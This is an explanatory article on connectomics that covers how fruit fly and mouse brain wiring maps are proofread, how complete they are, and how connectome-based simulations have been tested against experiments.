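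The teams also stopped proofreading at different points. In the male's central brain and right optic lobe, proofreaders examined loose fragments with as few as 50 synaptic connections. A program then attached about 200,000 smaller fragments, saving roughly another four person-years of work. The hemibrain team put extra effort into regions of special interest, such as those for navigation and memory of smells. The projects weren't independent, because nearly everyone who proofread the male map had worked on earlier ones.

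The figures suggest that correcting a map of a whole fly brain with recent methods takes roughly a few dozen person-years, while tracing it by hand at the pace of the worm project would take thousands. The worm figure is partly a guess and covers more than tracing, so this comparison overstates the software's advantage. *CAVE*, a 2025 paper on the system FlyWire used for editing, estimates more cautiously that correcting an automated segmentation is 10 to 100 times faster than reconstructing neurons purely by hand. Even so, a fly brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone*, a Google Research post on the male map.

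### What "complete" means

Biologists call these maps complete, and they do include nearly every neuron. Berg and colleagues checked theirs against the cell nuclei that software had found in the images. Of 141,780 neuronal nuclei, 98.9% were part of a proofread neuron. Nearly all the others probably belonged to neurons that someone had proofread without managing to connect the cell body.

The connections are much less complete. The presynaptic (sending) site of a fly synapse usually sits on a thick branch and faces several postsynaptic (receiving) sites, an average of 6.7 in the hemibrain. The postsynaptic sites are mostly on twigs, and proofreaders left most loose twigs alone. As a result, 93.7% of presynaptic sites in FlyWire belong to proofread neurons, but only 44.7% of postsynaptic sites do. The rest are on fragments that nobody has assigned to a neuron.

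Biologists can use a synapse to work out which neuron signals to which only if both of its ends have been assigned to neurons. In FlyWire, 54.5 million synapses meet this condition, about 42% of the 130 million that the software detected. Berg and colleagues argue that this share is the more useful measure, and report 40.1% for the male. Within the hemibrain, the share ranges from 85% in part of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, to less than 20% in the lateral horn, another region that handles smells.

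These figures are consistent with FlyWire's very high accuracy score. Expert proofreaders rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons, and the originals scored 99.2% against the corrected versions. The score combines the share of the original volume that was right with the share of the true volume that the original included. Twigs take up little volume, so a neuron could score well with many of its inputs missing.

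A map with fewer than half the synapses can still include most of the strong connections. Suppose two neurons share 10 synapses, and each synapse independently has a 42% chance of being on the map. The chance that all 10 are missing is 0.58 to the power of 10, or about 0.4%, while a connection of one synapse would be missing 58% of the time. This is consistent with Dorkenwald and colleagues' view that the map includes nearly all connections of more than nine synapses. The strengths are less reliable. On average only about four of the 10 synapses would appear, and 58% of the time there would be fewer than five, so the connection would fail the five-synapse test. Losses also aren't independent, because when a twig is missing, so are all its synapses.

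Closing the gap by hand would be slow. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that raising the postsynaptic share from 44.7% to 50% would mean proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments. That would take nearly eight person-years at 79 seconds per fragment, or about 14 at the rate Berg and colleagues assume for such work, 200 fragments a day. By comparison, proofreading the whole brain took 33 person-years. The male map has 84.6 million loose fragments, most with very few synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that substantial improvement will have to come from better images, alignment and segmentation.

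### Deciding when to stop

If a map can't be finished, a project needs another way to decide when to stop. Most projects have relied on judgement and budget. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, propose tracking network-wide statistics and stopping when further edits hardly change them.

They developed the rule on a map of a zebrafish's spinal cord that had received about 50,000 edits. They reconstructed the map at 11 points in its editing history and calculated 15 statistics for each version, including the number of separate groups of neurons with no connections between them and how unequally connections were distributed among neurons. They then fitted a curve to each statistic to estimate where it would level off and how many edits that would take.

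The number of separate groups illustrates the diminishing returns from editing. It levels off at about 807, and should be halfway there after about 24,000 edits, 90% of the way after 52,000, and 99% after 82,000. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes more edits than the first half. The six zebrafish statistics that had a predictable limit needed an average of about 71,000 edits to reach 99%. Martinez and colleagues recommend continuing to 89,000, one standard deviation above that average, and estimate that the work is at least 85% done.

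They tried the same method on the hemibrain, whose proofreading had already ended after 1,732,048 edits. Twelve of the 15 statistics approached a limit, and together they had passed 95% of their projected values. This result is consistent with the hemibrain team's decision to stop, but doesn't independently show that it was right.

Statistics can stabilize while a map is still incomplete. Martinez and colleagues put the share of synapses traced at both ends at 36% in the hemibrain, and the zebrafish map is only approaching 20%. If proofreaders consistently leave out twigs, the statistics may settle at the values for a network without twigs. The combined estimate also excludes statistics that showed no signs of levelling off, so nine of the zebrafish statistics had no influence on the stopping point.

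The rule also cannot show whether a map is good enough for a particular question, as Martinez and colleagues acknowledge. In *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, Lin and colleagues analysed an earlier version of FlyWire with 127,978 neurons. They expected later additions to make little difference to their whole-network results. But most of the missing neurons were photoreceptors, the cells that detect light, so that version lacked the starting point for tracing how the fly sees.

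The method has a more practical weakness as a budgeting tool, because its forecasts become steady only after more than half the work is done. The zebrafish forecast became steady after about 40,000 edits, 56% of the estimated total, and the hemibrain forecast after 1.2 million, about 70%. Converting edits into costs also requires knowing how fast a project's own editors work. The zebrafish edits took about 5,300 hours, or more than six minutes each, nearly five times FlyWire's average.

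### Naming the neurons

A corrected segmentation is a list of numbered shapes. To use it, biologists need to know which shapes match neurons that other laboratories have already studied, and which of the 139,255 neurons belong to the same cell type. The 33 person-years don't include this additional work. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel and colleagues (2024) describe how they did it for FlyWire, collecting over 870,000 annotations. These range from broad classes, such as whether a neuron carries signals into the brain, out of it, or only within it, to individual cell types.

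The atlas has 8,453 cell types. Of these, 3,643 came from proposals in the hemibrain and 4,581 were new, mostly from regions that the hemibrain didn't cover. Grouping neurons by type makes the map much easier to think about and simplifies simulations built on the wiring.

Schlegel and colleagues reused the earlier labels by first warping the hemibrain's neurons into FlyWire's coordinates, so that the two brains overlapped. A program scored how closely each pair of neurons matched in shape, and people reviewed the candidates. The clear matches gave the two brains some labels in common, which let the researchers compare the harder cases by their partners as well as their shapes. Two similar-looking cells are more likely to be the same type if they connect to the same types of neuron.

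The hemibrain's cell-type labels were less reliable than its neuron shapes. About 99% of its neurons probably have a close match in FlyWire, but only 56% of its 5,235 proposed types carried over unchanged. Another 13% had to be merged or split, and 32% could not be found again with confidence. One cause was that the edge of the hemibrain sample had cut off many neurons, but Schlegel and colleagues thought most of the lost types reflected peculiarities of one animal. The hemibrain team had split groups when in doubt, reasoning that someone could merge them later. Many of the groups instead needed reshuffling, because with only one brain even experts couldn't tell a real difference between types from ordinary variation.

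Schlegel and colleagues therefore redefined a type as a group of neurons that each resemble neurons in a different brain more closely than they resemble any others in their own. In practice, they looked for clusters with roughly equal numbers of neurons from three hemispheres: FlyWire's left and right, and the hemibrain. For instance, the hemibrain type AOTU063 has six neurons in each hemisphere, all with the same general shape. Their connections divide them into two groups, each with equal numbers from every hemisphere, so the type should probably be split.

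For regions outside the hemibrain, Schlegel and colleagues could compare only FlyWire's two hemispheres, which is a weaker test. To see how much weaker, they took neurons found in both FlyWire hemispheres and the hemibrain, defined cell types using two of the three hemispheres, and then added the third. About 70% of the new types stayed the same or needed only a simple merge or split.

Shared types also let researchers check which connections recur. A connection of more than ten synapses in one hemisphere appeared in each of the others at least about 90% of the time. A single-synapse connection in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given hemisphere of FlyWire. So the weak connections that these maps are most likely to miss are also the ones that vary most between flies, or that the software is most likely to have detected falsely. Even strong connections vary in size. Among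 those with 30 synapses in the hemibrain, a quarter had fewer than 13 in FlyWire.

Annotation also improved the tracing, because a neuron that resembles no other of its supposed type often contains a segmentation error. During annotation, biologists also discovered that the whole set of original images was a mirror image of the real brain. They had noticed that the cells entering the asymmetric body, a small structure that differs between the two sides of a fly's brain, seemed to be on the wrong side.

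Eckstein and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the appearance of a neuron's synapses, which chemical messenger the neuron releases. It was right for 94% of neurons with known messengers. The messenger usually indicates whether a neuron excites or inhibits its partners, which the worm's images couldn't show, but the effect also depends on the receiving cell.

Berg and colleagues had much more to reuse when they made the male map. They defined 11,691 types and matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a type in at least one earlier map. They had to revise the labels of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons, whereas matching the hemibrain to FlyWire had meant revising over 44% of types. The first percentage counts neurons and the second counts types, so comparing them exaggerates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. But FlyWire's types, unlike most of the hemibrain's, had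 already passed a comparison between hemispheres.

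## What the fruit fly connectome has and has not explained

In April 2012, the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Anthony Movshon debated at Columbia University whether connectomes were worth making (Hutton, *Brain Brawl*). Seung, who later helped lead FlyWire, argued that the best way to understand perception, memory and conditions such as schizophrenia was to trace all the connections between a brain's neurons. Movshon, who studies vision at New York University, replied that one animal's synapses are the wrong level of detail, since the important patterns are those that different brains share. He also doubted that anyone could work out from the connections what computation they carry out.

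The worm was an awkward precedent for Seung, because biologists had known its wiring diagram for 26 years. According to NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), he suggested that the worm was a special case because its neurons were hard to record from. Carl Zimmer, one of the moderators, pointed out that this shouldn't matter if wiring explained function.

Movshon later put his view more precisely in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate* (2016). He accepted that the form of a circuit constrains its function, but held that knowing the form is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding the brain. He preferred to start from models of what a computation is for. His opponent, Moritz Helmstaedter, replied that recordings had clearly refuted few of the many existing theories of how the cortex computes, and that wiring might be the missing evidence.

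The fly allows a fairer test of what a connectome can explain than the worm did in 2012, because biologists can record from many of the fly's neurons and switch chosen types on or off with light. Its strong connections also recur from one fly to the next, which answers much of Movshon's worry about relying on a single animal. The remaining question is how tightly the wiring constrains function, which researchers can measure by building a model from the wiring and checking its predictions.

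### Predicting feeding and grooming from synapse counts

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from an earlier version of FlyWire. Each simulated neuron has a voltage, v, that rests at −52 millivolts. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. A second quantity, g, represents the input that the neuron has recently received. The rules are:

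change in v per millisecond = (g − (v + 52)) ÷ 20

change in g per millisecond = −g ÷ 5

when an upstream neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 × the number of synapses

The last change is positive if the upstream neuron excites its partners and negative if it inhibits them. Input therefore pushes v up or down for a few milliseconds, and v then gradually returns to its resting value. Under these rules, about 160 excitatory synapses must act together to make a resting neuron fire.

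Shiu and colleagues fitted only one value, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and took the others from earlier work on flies. They chose 0.275 so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Because of this choice, the simulation's response to sugar isn't a successful prediction, but it does depend on the wiring. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation with the original wiring. This comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because they had tuned the model to it.

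A better test was to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the simulation and in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect also made the fly lift its proboscis. The simulation therefore found 10 of the 14 types that worked. This is more informative than its overall accuracy of 95%, because guessing "no effect" every time would have been 87% accurate.

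Some predictions contradicted what biologists expected. Earlier work had linked one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, to an attraction to low salt. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not fully when the sugar was strong. Shiu and colleagues then activated the real neurons with light, and the flies behaved as predicted with both weak and strong sugar.

The simulation also predicted responses in the grooming circuit well. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings confirmed it, although one would expect both groups to activate it from the synapse counts alone. In the simulation, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but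 nobody had tested this mechanism in a fly.

Of the simulation's 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding the screen of 106 neuron types. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. In real flies, however, activating the inhibitory neuron Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The simulation also underestimated the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea, it impaired feeding as if they had silenced the neuron.

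It also mattered which connections excite and which inhibit. Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate, a chemical messenger that can do either in flies, always inhibits. When they assumed that it always excites, the model no longer predicted that bitter and Ir94e neurons suppress feeding. So some of the model's best results depend on information that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain.

### Training the unknown values of the visual system

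Synapse counts and a single fitted value are unlikely to be enough for computations that depend on precise timing. To detect motion, for example, a fly has to compare what it sees now with what it saw a moment ago. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) therefore fixed the wiring of the motion pathways and used machine learning to find the missing values.

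Many neurons in this part of the brain don't fire in pulses, so the model uses continuously changing voltages. In simple form, each neuron follows this rule:

time constant × rate of change of voltage = resting voltage − voltage + total input

input from one neuron = ± strength per synapse × number of synapses × the sender's voltage above a threshold

Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, which determines how quickly they respond. Each pair of connected types shares a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 unknown values for 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

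Lappalainen and colleagues trained these values on video clips, without any recordings from flies. The task was to estimate the direction and speed of movement in each part of the picture. A small additional network computed the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity at one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

| | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
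| Neurons | All alike, silent at rest | Alike within each of 64 types |
| Wiring | One whole brain | One local pattern, repeated across the eye's field of view |
| Strength of a connection | Synapse count × one value for the brain | Synapse count × one value per pair of types |
| Excitation or inhibition | Predicted from images of synapses | Inferred from gene activity |
| Fitted values | 1 | 734 |
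| Fitted to | One motor neuron's response to sugar | A motion task |
| Left out | Electrical junctions, neuropeptides, neuron shape, hunger and other internal states | Electrical junctions, neuromodulation, more complex synapses |

The researchers trained 50 models from different starting points and compared the best ten with recordings from 26 earlier studies. One test was whether the models could predict if each type of neuron responds more to light or to dark. Their median prediction was right for all 32 types whose preference was already known, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's motion detectors, respond to moving bright edges and moving dark edges respectively.

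They then removed parts of the method. With the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, the models still predicted light and dark preferences well but predicted the direction of motion badly. Models trained with only a coarse diagram of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly. The model needed both the task, which is the kind of functional knowledge Movshon wanted to start from, and the detailed wiring, which Seung wanted to collect.

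This approach requires researchers to know what a circuit is for. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, so choosing the task was easy. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) attempted the harder problem of inferring function from wiring alone. He predicted that six types of neuron belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and signal the orientation of nearby edges. He left these predictions for experimenters to test.

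The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2025 study in which Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin recorded from visual neurons and found that their responses didn't always match the predictions of connectome-based models. Neuron types that shared some connections, such as an input from the same type, didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin concluded that such models may roughly describe what a brain region does but are unreliable for individual neuron types.

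### The same wiring can behave in different ways

Lappalainen and colleagues also found that their 50 models, which all had the same wiring, made different predictions about some neurons. In living flies, the neuron type T4c responds to upward motion. T4c cells preferred upward motion in some models and downward motion in others, and in the rest they had no preference. On average, errors were only 0.4% larger in models with the wrong direction than in those with the right one, and 1.1% larger in models with no preference.

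A recording resolved the disagreement. When the researchers kept only the models that matched the known behaviour of T4c, those models also correctly predicted the light and dark preferences of two of its inputs, Mi4 and Mi9. The downward models had reversed these preferences.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this effect. They used a simulated network, the "teacher", to represent a brain. A second network, the "student", had the same wiring but not the same individual neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and checked whether it could predict the activity of the others.

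Two neurons are enough to show how a recording helps. Suppose A and B excite each other through one synapse each. At each step, A's activity becomes a times B's previous activity, and B's becomes b times A's. The numbers a and b are the neurons' gains, which don't appear in the wiring diagram. A brief stimulus sets A to 16 and B to 0, with these results over five steps:

| Gains | Activity of A | Activity of B |
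|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 16, 0, 16, 0, 16 | 0, 16, 0, 16, 0 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 16, 0, 4, 0, 1 | 0, 8, 0, 2, 0 |
| a = 0.25, b = 1 | 16, 0, 4, 0, 1 | 0, 16, 0, 4, 0 |

The circuit remembers the stimulus indefinitely with the gains in the top row but soon forgets it with the others. A recording of A would show which happens. It would also reveal when B is active and how quickly B's activity fades, but not how strong that activity is, because A behaves identically in the last two rows. One measurement of B would determine its strength. Without the wiring diagram, a recording of A would provide no information about B, since the two might not be connected.

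In larger networks, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a small number of recordings let the student network predict the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance. Without the connectome, the predictions failed. The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, not on how many neurons it has. A large circuit whose activity follows only a few patterns might therefore need few recordings. The theory can also be used to estimate which neurons would be most useful to record next.

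The student's wiring matches the teacher's perfectly, whereas real connectomes have missing synapses and leave out signals that bypass synapses. Even so, the result suggests that a map that doesn't determine behaviour by itself can still make each recording more informative.

How much a connectome helps also depends on how sparse the wiring is. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this by reconstructing artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they knew which neurons connected but not how strongly, the median correlation between the reconstructed and original activity was 0.85 if 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 if 80% did. When they also had rough estimates of the strengths, the median correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. This is encouraging for brains, where most pairs of neurons have no direct connection.

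### The head-direction ring

The fly's sense of direction is probably the best example of an explanation that combines theory, recording and wiring. The theory came first, in the mid-1990s, when theorists proposed the "ring attractor" to explain how certain neurons in rats track which way the head is pointing.

In such a network, neurons form a ring in which each position represents a heading. Neighbours excite each other, while inhibition acts across the whole ring. As a result, only one cluster of active neurons, known as the bump, can survive at a time, and it sustains itself without outside input. When the animal turns, other neurons take the bump's signal and pass it one step further round the ring, with one set for left turns and another for right. The bump's position then keeps a running total of the turns:

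new heading = old heading + turning speed × time

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded a bump of activity moving around a ring-shaped structure in the central complex, the fly's navigation centre. The bump followed the fly's turns even in darkness. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring, which created a second bump. The original bump disappeared, and the new one persisted and moved as a natural one would. This was strong evidence for the theory, which predicts that only one bump can survive.

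The detailed wiring came last, although light microscopes had already revealed the rough layout. Scientific American's *Mapping the Brain to Understand the Mind* describes an October 2021 connectome of the navigation region, which revealed new types of neuron. The connectome let biologists identify the cells and connections that could sustain the bump and move it. Theorists had the central idea more than two decades before anyone had the full diagram, which supports Movshon's view that models of a computation's purpose are a good place to start. But the theory alone wasn't enough to determine which cells in a fly carry out the computation, or how the compass affects steering.

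A newer map has suggested two hypotheses about how flies steer, both based on anatomy. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped a female fly's brain and nerve cord together, which took about 39 person-years of proofreading. Neurons called PFL1 compare the fly's heading with the direction it wants to go, but earlier maps hadn't fully revealed where their signals went next. In the new map, those signals lead to neurons that probably steer the fly in flight. The map also shows a pathway that could carry steering commands back to the compass, so that it could update before the fly turns.

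### Tracing control from brain to body

The combined map also bears on an old disagreement about how animals control their behaviour. One view is that the brain gathers information from the senses, chooses an action and sends commands to the body. Another is that many local circuits each control part of the body and coordinate only loosely.

To compare these views with the wiring, Bates and colleagues roughly estimated how strongly any neuron could influence any other. They simulated a steady signal in one neuron and let it spread, weighting each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's total synapses. They then measured how much of the signal eventually reached each neuron, and repeated this to produce about 24 billion scores.

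Most neurons that control muscles, glands or internal organs had the highest scores for influence from sensors in the same part of the body. Neurons that move the throat, for instance, scored highest for influence from throat sensors, which suggests a feedback loop. Longer pathways connect these loops. The map contains 1,316 neurons that carry signals from the brain down to the nerve cord and 1,849 that carry signals up, compared with 1,031 that directly control muscles, glands and organs. These numbers suggest that the brain sends more than a few simple commands.

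Bates and colleagues grouped the ascending and descending neurons by their connections and linked many of the groups to behaviours such as walking, feeding and escape. Biologists already knew the functions of only 9.3% of these neurons, so most of the labels are guesses based on connections. Some of these guesses can be tested with clear experiments. For example, one descending neuron makes the fly land, and its connections could allow it to extend the legs. An ascending neuron that receives signals from the legs can inhibit this descending neuron, so the fly may stop extending its legs when they touch a surface. If so, silencing the ascending neuron should disrupt the end of a landing.

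The scores are much stronger evidence for local control as a description of the fly's anatomy than as an explanation of its behavior. They are calculated as if neurons simply add up their inputs, with no distinction between excitatory and inhibitory connections, so a high score could mean that one neuron drives another or silences it. In the worm, many directly connected neurons had no measurable effect on each other. Bates and colleagues themselves call the scores "no substitute for experiments".

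Different assumptions about how neurons respond can also lead to very different pictures of the same wiring. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* compares its results with studies that count the steps between neurons in the fly brain. Those studies find short paths between almost any pair, which might allow signals to spread throughout the brain. The paper's model of how activity would flow instead shows small groups of neurons, with each group barely affecting the others. The paper concludes that deciding between these pictures would require stimulating neurons and measuring the effects.

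### What a working simulation shows

A simulated animal can behave realistically even if researchers don't understand how the real one works. In April 2025, Srinivas Turaga, who also worked on the visual model, and his colleagues published a simulated fly body that walks and flies. The Transmitter reports that an ordinary artificial neural network, rather than the connectome, controlled it. The simulation shows that the virtual body can produce these movements and that a trained controller can coordinate them, but it provides no evidence about which neurons a real fly uses.

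Turaga hopes to replace the simulated fly's controller with one based on the wiring of the brain and nerve cord. If researchers trained the missing values until the fly walked, it would still be unclear whether the model worked like a real fly. The same doubt applies to simulated worms that crawl convincingly. A model can perform well even when parts of it are wrong. For example, the visual models with T4c cells tuned to the wrong direction performed almost as well as the others.

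A simulation built from a single connectome also cannot reproduce how connections change as a fly learns without further data, because the connectome records one moment in one fly's life. The connectome also lacks electrical junctions. Eve Marder, who studies small neural circuits, expects these to considerably change how the circuits are understood, because they may provide parallel routes through a circuit.

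Silencing the same neurons in a simulation and in living flies is a more demanding test than watching a simulated fly walk. Shiu and colleagues did this for the response to water. They silenced six neuron types that the simulation predicted the fly would need to extend its proboscis, and five proved necessary. They also silenced five others that respond to water in the simulation but were predicted to be unnecessary, and the prediction was right for four. The exception was Usnea, the neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

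## The mouse brain: what automation saves and what a full map would cost

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly's, and biologists have mapped only small parts of it synapse by synapse. If correcting each reconstructed neuron took as much human work as it did for the fly, the whole brain would take more than 16,000 person-years. Other estimates range from about 1,000 to 100,000 person-years, depending mainly on assumptions about how much work software can do without people.

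### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, said it was no use asking for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. In 2016 the US government began a $100 million effort to map that much of a mouse's brain, as The New York Times (2025) recounts. More than 150 researchers worked on the project, called MICrONS, over seven years, according to the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025).

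*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers first used a microscope to record the activity of an estimated 75,909 neurons in a living mouse. The neurons were spread across four visual areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. During the recording, the mouse stood on a treadmill and watched film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns.

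The team then cut the same tissue, a block of about 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, into nearly 28,000 slices. People watched the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. Software then reconstructed more than 200,000 cells, including many that are not neurons, and detected 524 million synapses. By comparing these detections with 8,611 synapses marked by hand, the researchers estimated that the software had found 89% of the real synapses and that 96% of its detections were correct.

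Proofreaders have worked only on the larger of the block's two sections, which contains about 65% of the slices. By September 2024 that section had received 1,046,656 edits. Of its 84,035 separately segmented neurons, only 1,433 (1.7%) have proofread axons, and proofreaders followed some of those axons much further than others. For one study, they fully corrected both the axon and the dendrites within the section for just 85 neurons.

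The map is more useful than it seems from these numbers, because the software traced dendrites very well. When it assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron, it was right about 99% of the time. Once someone has corrected an axon, biologists can therefore identify most of the cells it contacts, even if nobody has proofread those cells. In one example from Bae and colleagues, 1,053 of an axon's 1,412 synapses were on an identifiable cell. But the map rarely shows where a neuron's inputs come from, because most of the axons that contact it are still in pieces or wrongly joined to something else.

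### A wiring rule that needed recordings

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used the map to ask whether neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. Earlier studies had found this pattern in small volumes, mostly within a single layer of one visual area. Ding and colleagues tested it across layers and areas, using 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 of the neurons they connect to.

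To measure similarity, they trained an artificial neural network on the recordings until it could predict how each neuron would respond to a new video. They ran 250 new clips through this "digital twin" and calculated how closely the predicted responses of each pair of neurons matched. In separate mice, they checked that this gave similar results to measuring the responses directly.

Neurons that lie close together may respond alike and also have more chances to connect, which could produce the pattern by itself. Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with bystanders, neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse. If axons made synapses with whatever they passed, the partners and bystanders should have been equally similar to the neuron. The partners were more similar, both within and between brain areas. Similarity in the kind of image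 neurons respond to helped predict which nearby neurons an axon connected to, but similarity in the part of the visual field they cover did not.

This finding describes how the cortex is organised, but doesn't explain it in the sense of predicting the effects of interventions. Ding and colleagues did intervene on artificial networks they had trained to classify inputs. These networks developed a similar wiring rule, and removing connections between similar units harmed their performance more than removing random connections. That suggests what the rule might be for, but is only indirect evidence about mice.

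Nobody could have found the rule from the wiring diagram alone, because the diagram doesn't show what the neurons respond to. The recordings also had to come from the same mouse as the diagram because, unlike a worm's named neurons, individual neurons in the mouse cortex have no counterparts in other animals of the species.

Proofreading also mattered. In *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of excitatory neurons joined by four or more synapses. The uncorrected map contained over 10,000 such pairs, but about 97% of them came from false merges. Among the remaining pairs, 11 had recordings for both neurons. Their responses had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for pairs with fewer synapses. The sample is small, but the result fits the wiring rule, and the false pairs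 would have obscured it.

### How long a correction takes

Martinez and colleagues report that a MICrONS proofreader needed 43 minutes on average, including training time, to find, check and make a single split edit, which separates two wrongly joined pieces. That is more than 30 times FlyWire's average of 79 seconds per edit, though FlyWire's figure excludes training and covers easier corrections. The MICrONS effort took 2.5 person-years to deal with about 5,500 wrongly merged cells, or roughly 55 minutes per cell.

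Adding a missing piece to an axon is much quicker. Bae and colleagues say that a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 such edits a week, or one every four to six minutes in a 40-hour week. But an axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, so correcting a whole axon can take about 7 to 100 hours.

A million edits to the map would take about 44 person-years of labour at five minutes each, or 375 at 43 minutes each. The lower figure is probably much closer to the true total, because the 43-minute rate is for an unusually difficult task and software made more than 164,000 of the corrections.

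Proofreading is far faster in the retina, the sheet of nervous tissue at the back of the eye. *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) mapped nearly a square millimetre of a mouse's retina. Bipolar cells carry signals from the light detectors to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells adjust the signals on the way.

| Cell type | Median edits per cell | Median minutes per cell |
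|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 0 | 2 |
| Amacrine, narrow | 14 | 19 |
| Amacrine, medium | 33 | 34 |
| Amacrine, wide | 35 | 41 |
| Ganglion | 41 | 39 |

In 12 months, 28 researchers, 72 paid specialists and 11 volunteers proofread more than 25,000 of an estimated 100,000 cells. They concentrated on ganglion cells, finishing about 90% of them, compared with 29% of amacrine cells and 16% of bipolar cells. Ströh and colleagues therefore estimate that they have done 35% of the work, although they have proofread only 25% of the cells.

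An edit in the retina took about a minute, partly because the segmentation was good. Mapping the retina also involves less of the hardest work, which in the cortex is following thin axons through dense tissue. A ganglion cell's long axon leaves through the optic nerve, so the map contains only the beginning of it.

*Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs*, a 2025 study of a region involved in memory, gives an idea of how often automated tracing fails on such axons. It reports an average of 108 micrometres between errors. The longest excitatory axon that proofreaders traced in MICrONS was 18.9 millimetres long. At the same error rate, an automated trace of it would contain about 175 errors.

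### Faster people and fewer people

Automation can help proofreaders work faster or take over some of their work entirely. Faster proofreading is not enough for a whole mouse brain if people must still look at every neuron. The typical bipolar cell in the retina needed no edits but still took two minutes, presumably because someone had to inspect it. At that rate, inspecting the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take about 1,200 person-years.

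Celii and colleagues' NEURD software saves labour in both ways. It first reduces a neuron's shape to a branching diagram, with the cell body at the root and each unbranched stretch of fibre as one unit. It then applies rules based on what neurons normally look like. A dendrite shouldn't suddenly change width, for example, and an axon branch shouldn't double back sharply towards the cell body. NEURD cuts the neuron wherever it breaks a rule and returns everything beyond the cut to the pool of unassigned fragments.

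NEURD only removes material, so it can fix false merges but not false splits. Celii and colleagues compared its results with manual proofreading for the axons of 122 excitatory neurons:

| | Real synapses | False synapses | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before NEURD | 3,636 | 24,754 | 13% |
| After NEURD | 2,216 | 324 | 87% |

NEURD removed nearly all the false synapses, along with 39% of the real ones. The starting figure of 3,636 also leaves out real synapses on pieces of axon that the original segmentation failed to attach. Celii and colleagues argue that many analyses can tolerate missing synapses if those that remain are a representative sample. They may not always be representative, because each cut removes everything further along the branch, which probably makes synapses far from the cell body more likely to be lost.

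For the hardest false merges, in which several whole neurons are stuck together, NEURD suggested where to cut and a person decided. This made the work more than three times faster. For some simpler merges, proofreaders agreed with 99% or 95% of its cuts, depending on the type. Celii and colleagues then applied nearly 150,000 cuts of these types to the MICrONS map without having a person check each one. Making them by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken about six person-years.

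Checking a sample, as Celii and colleagues did, allows fewer people to do the work. The sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the map, so checking can take little work even for millions of neurons. But people can only estimate from a sample how often the software is wrong, not tell which of the unchecked neurons it got wrong, so a biologist who depends on one particular neuron will still want to inspect it.

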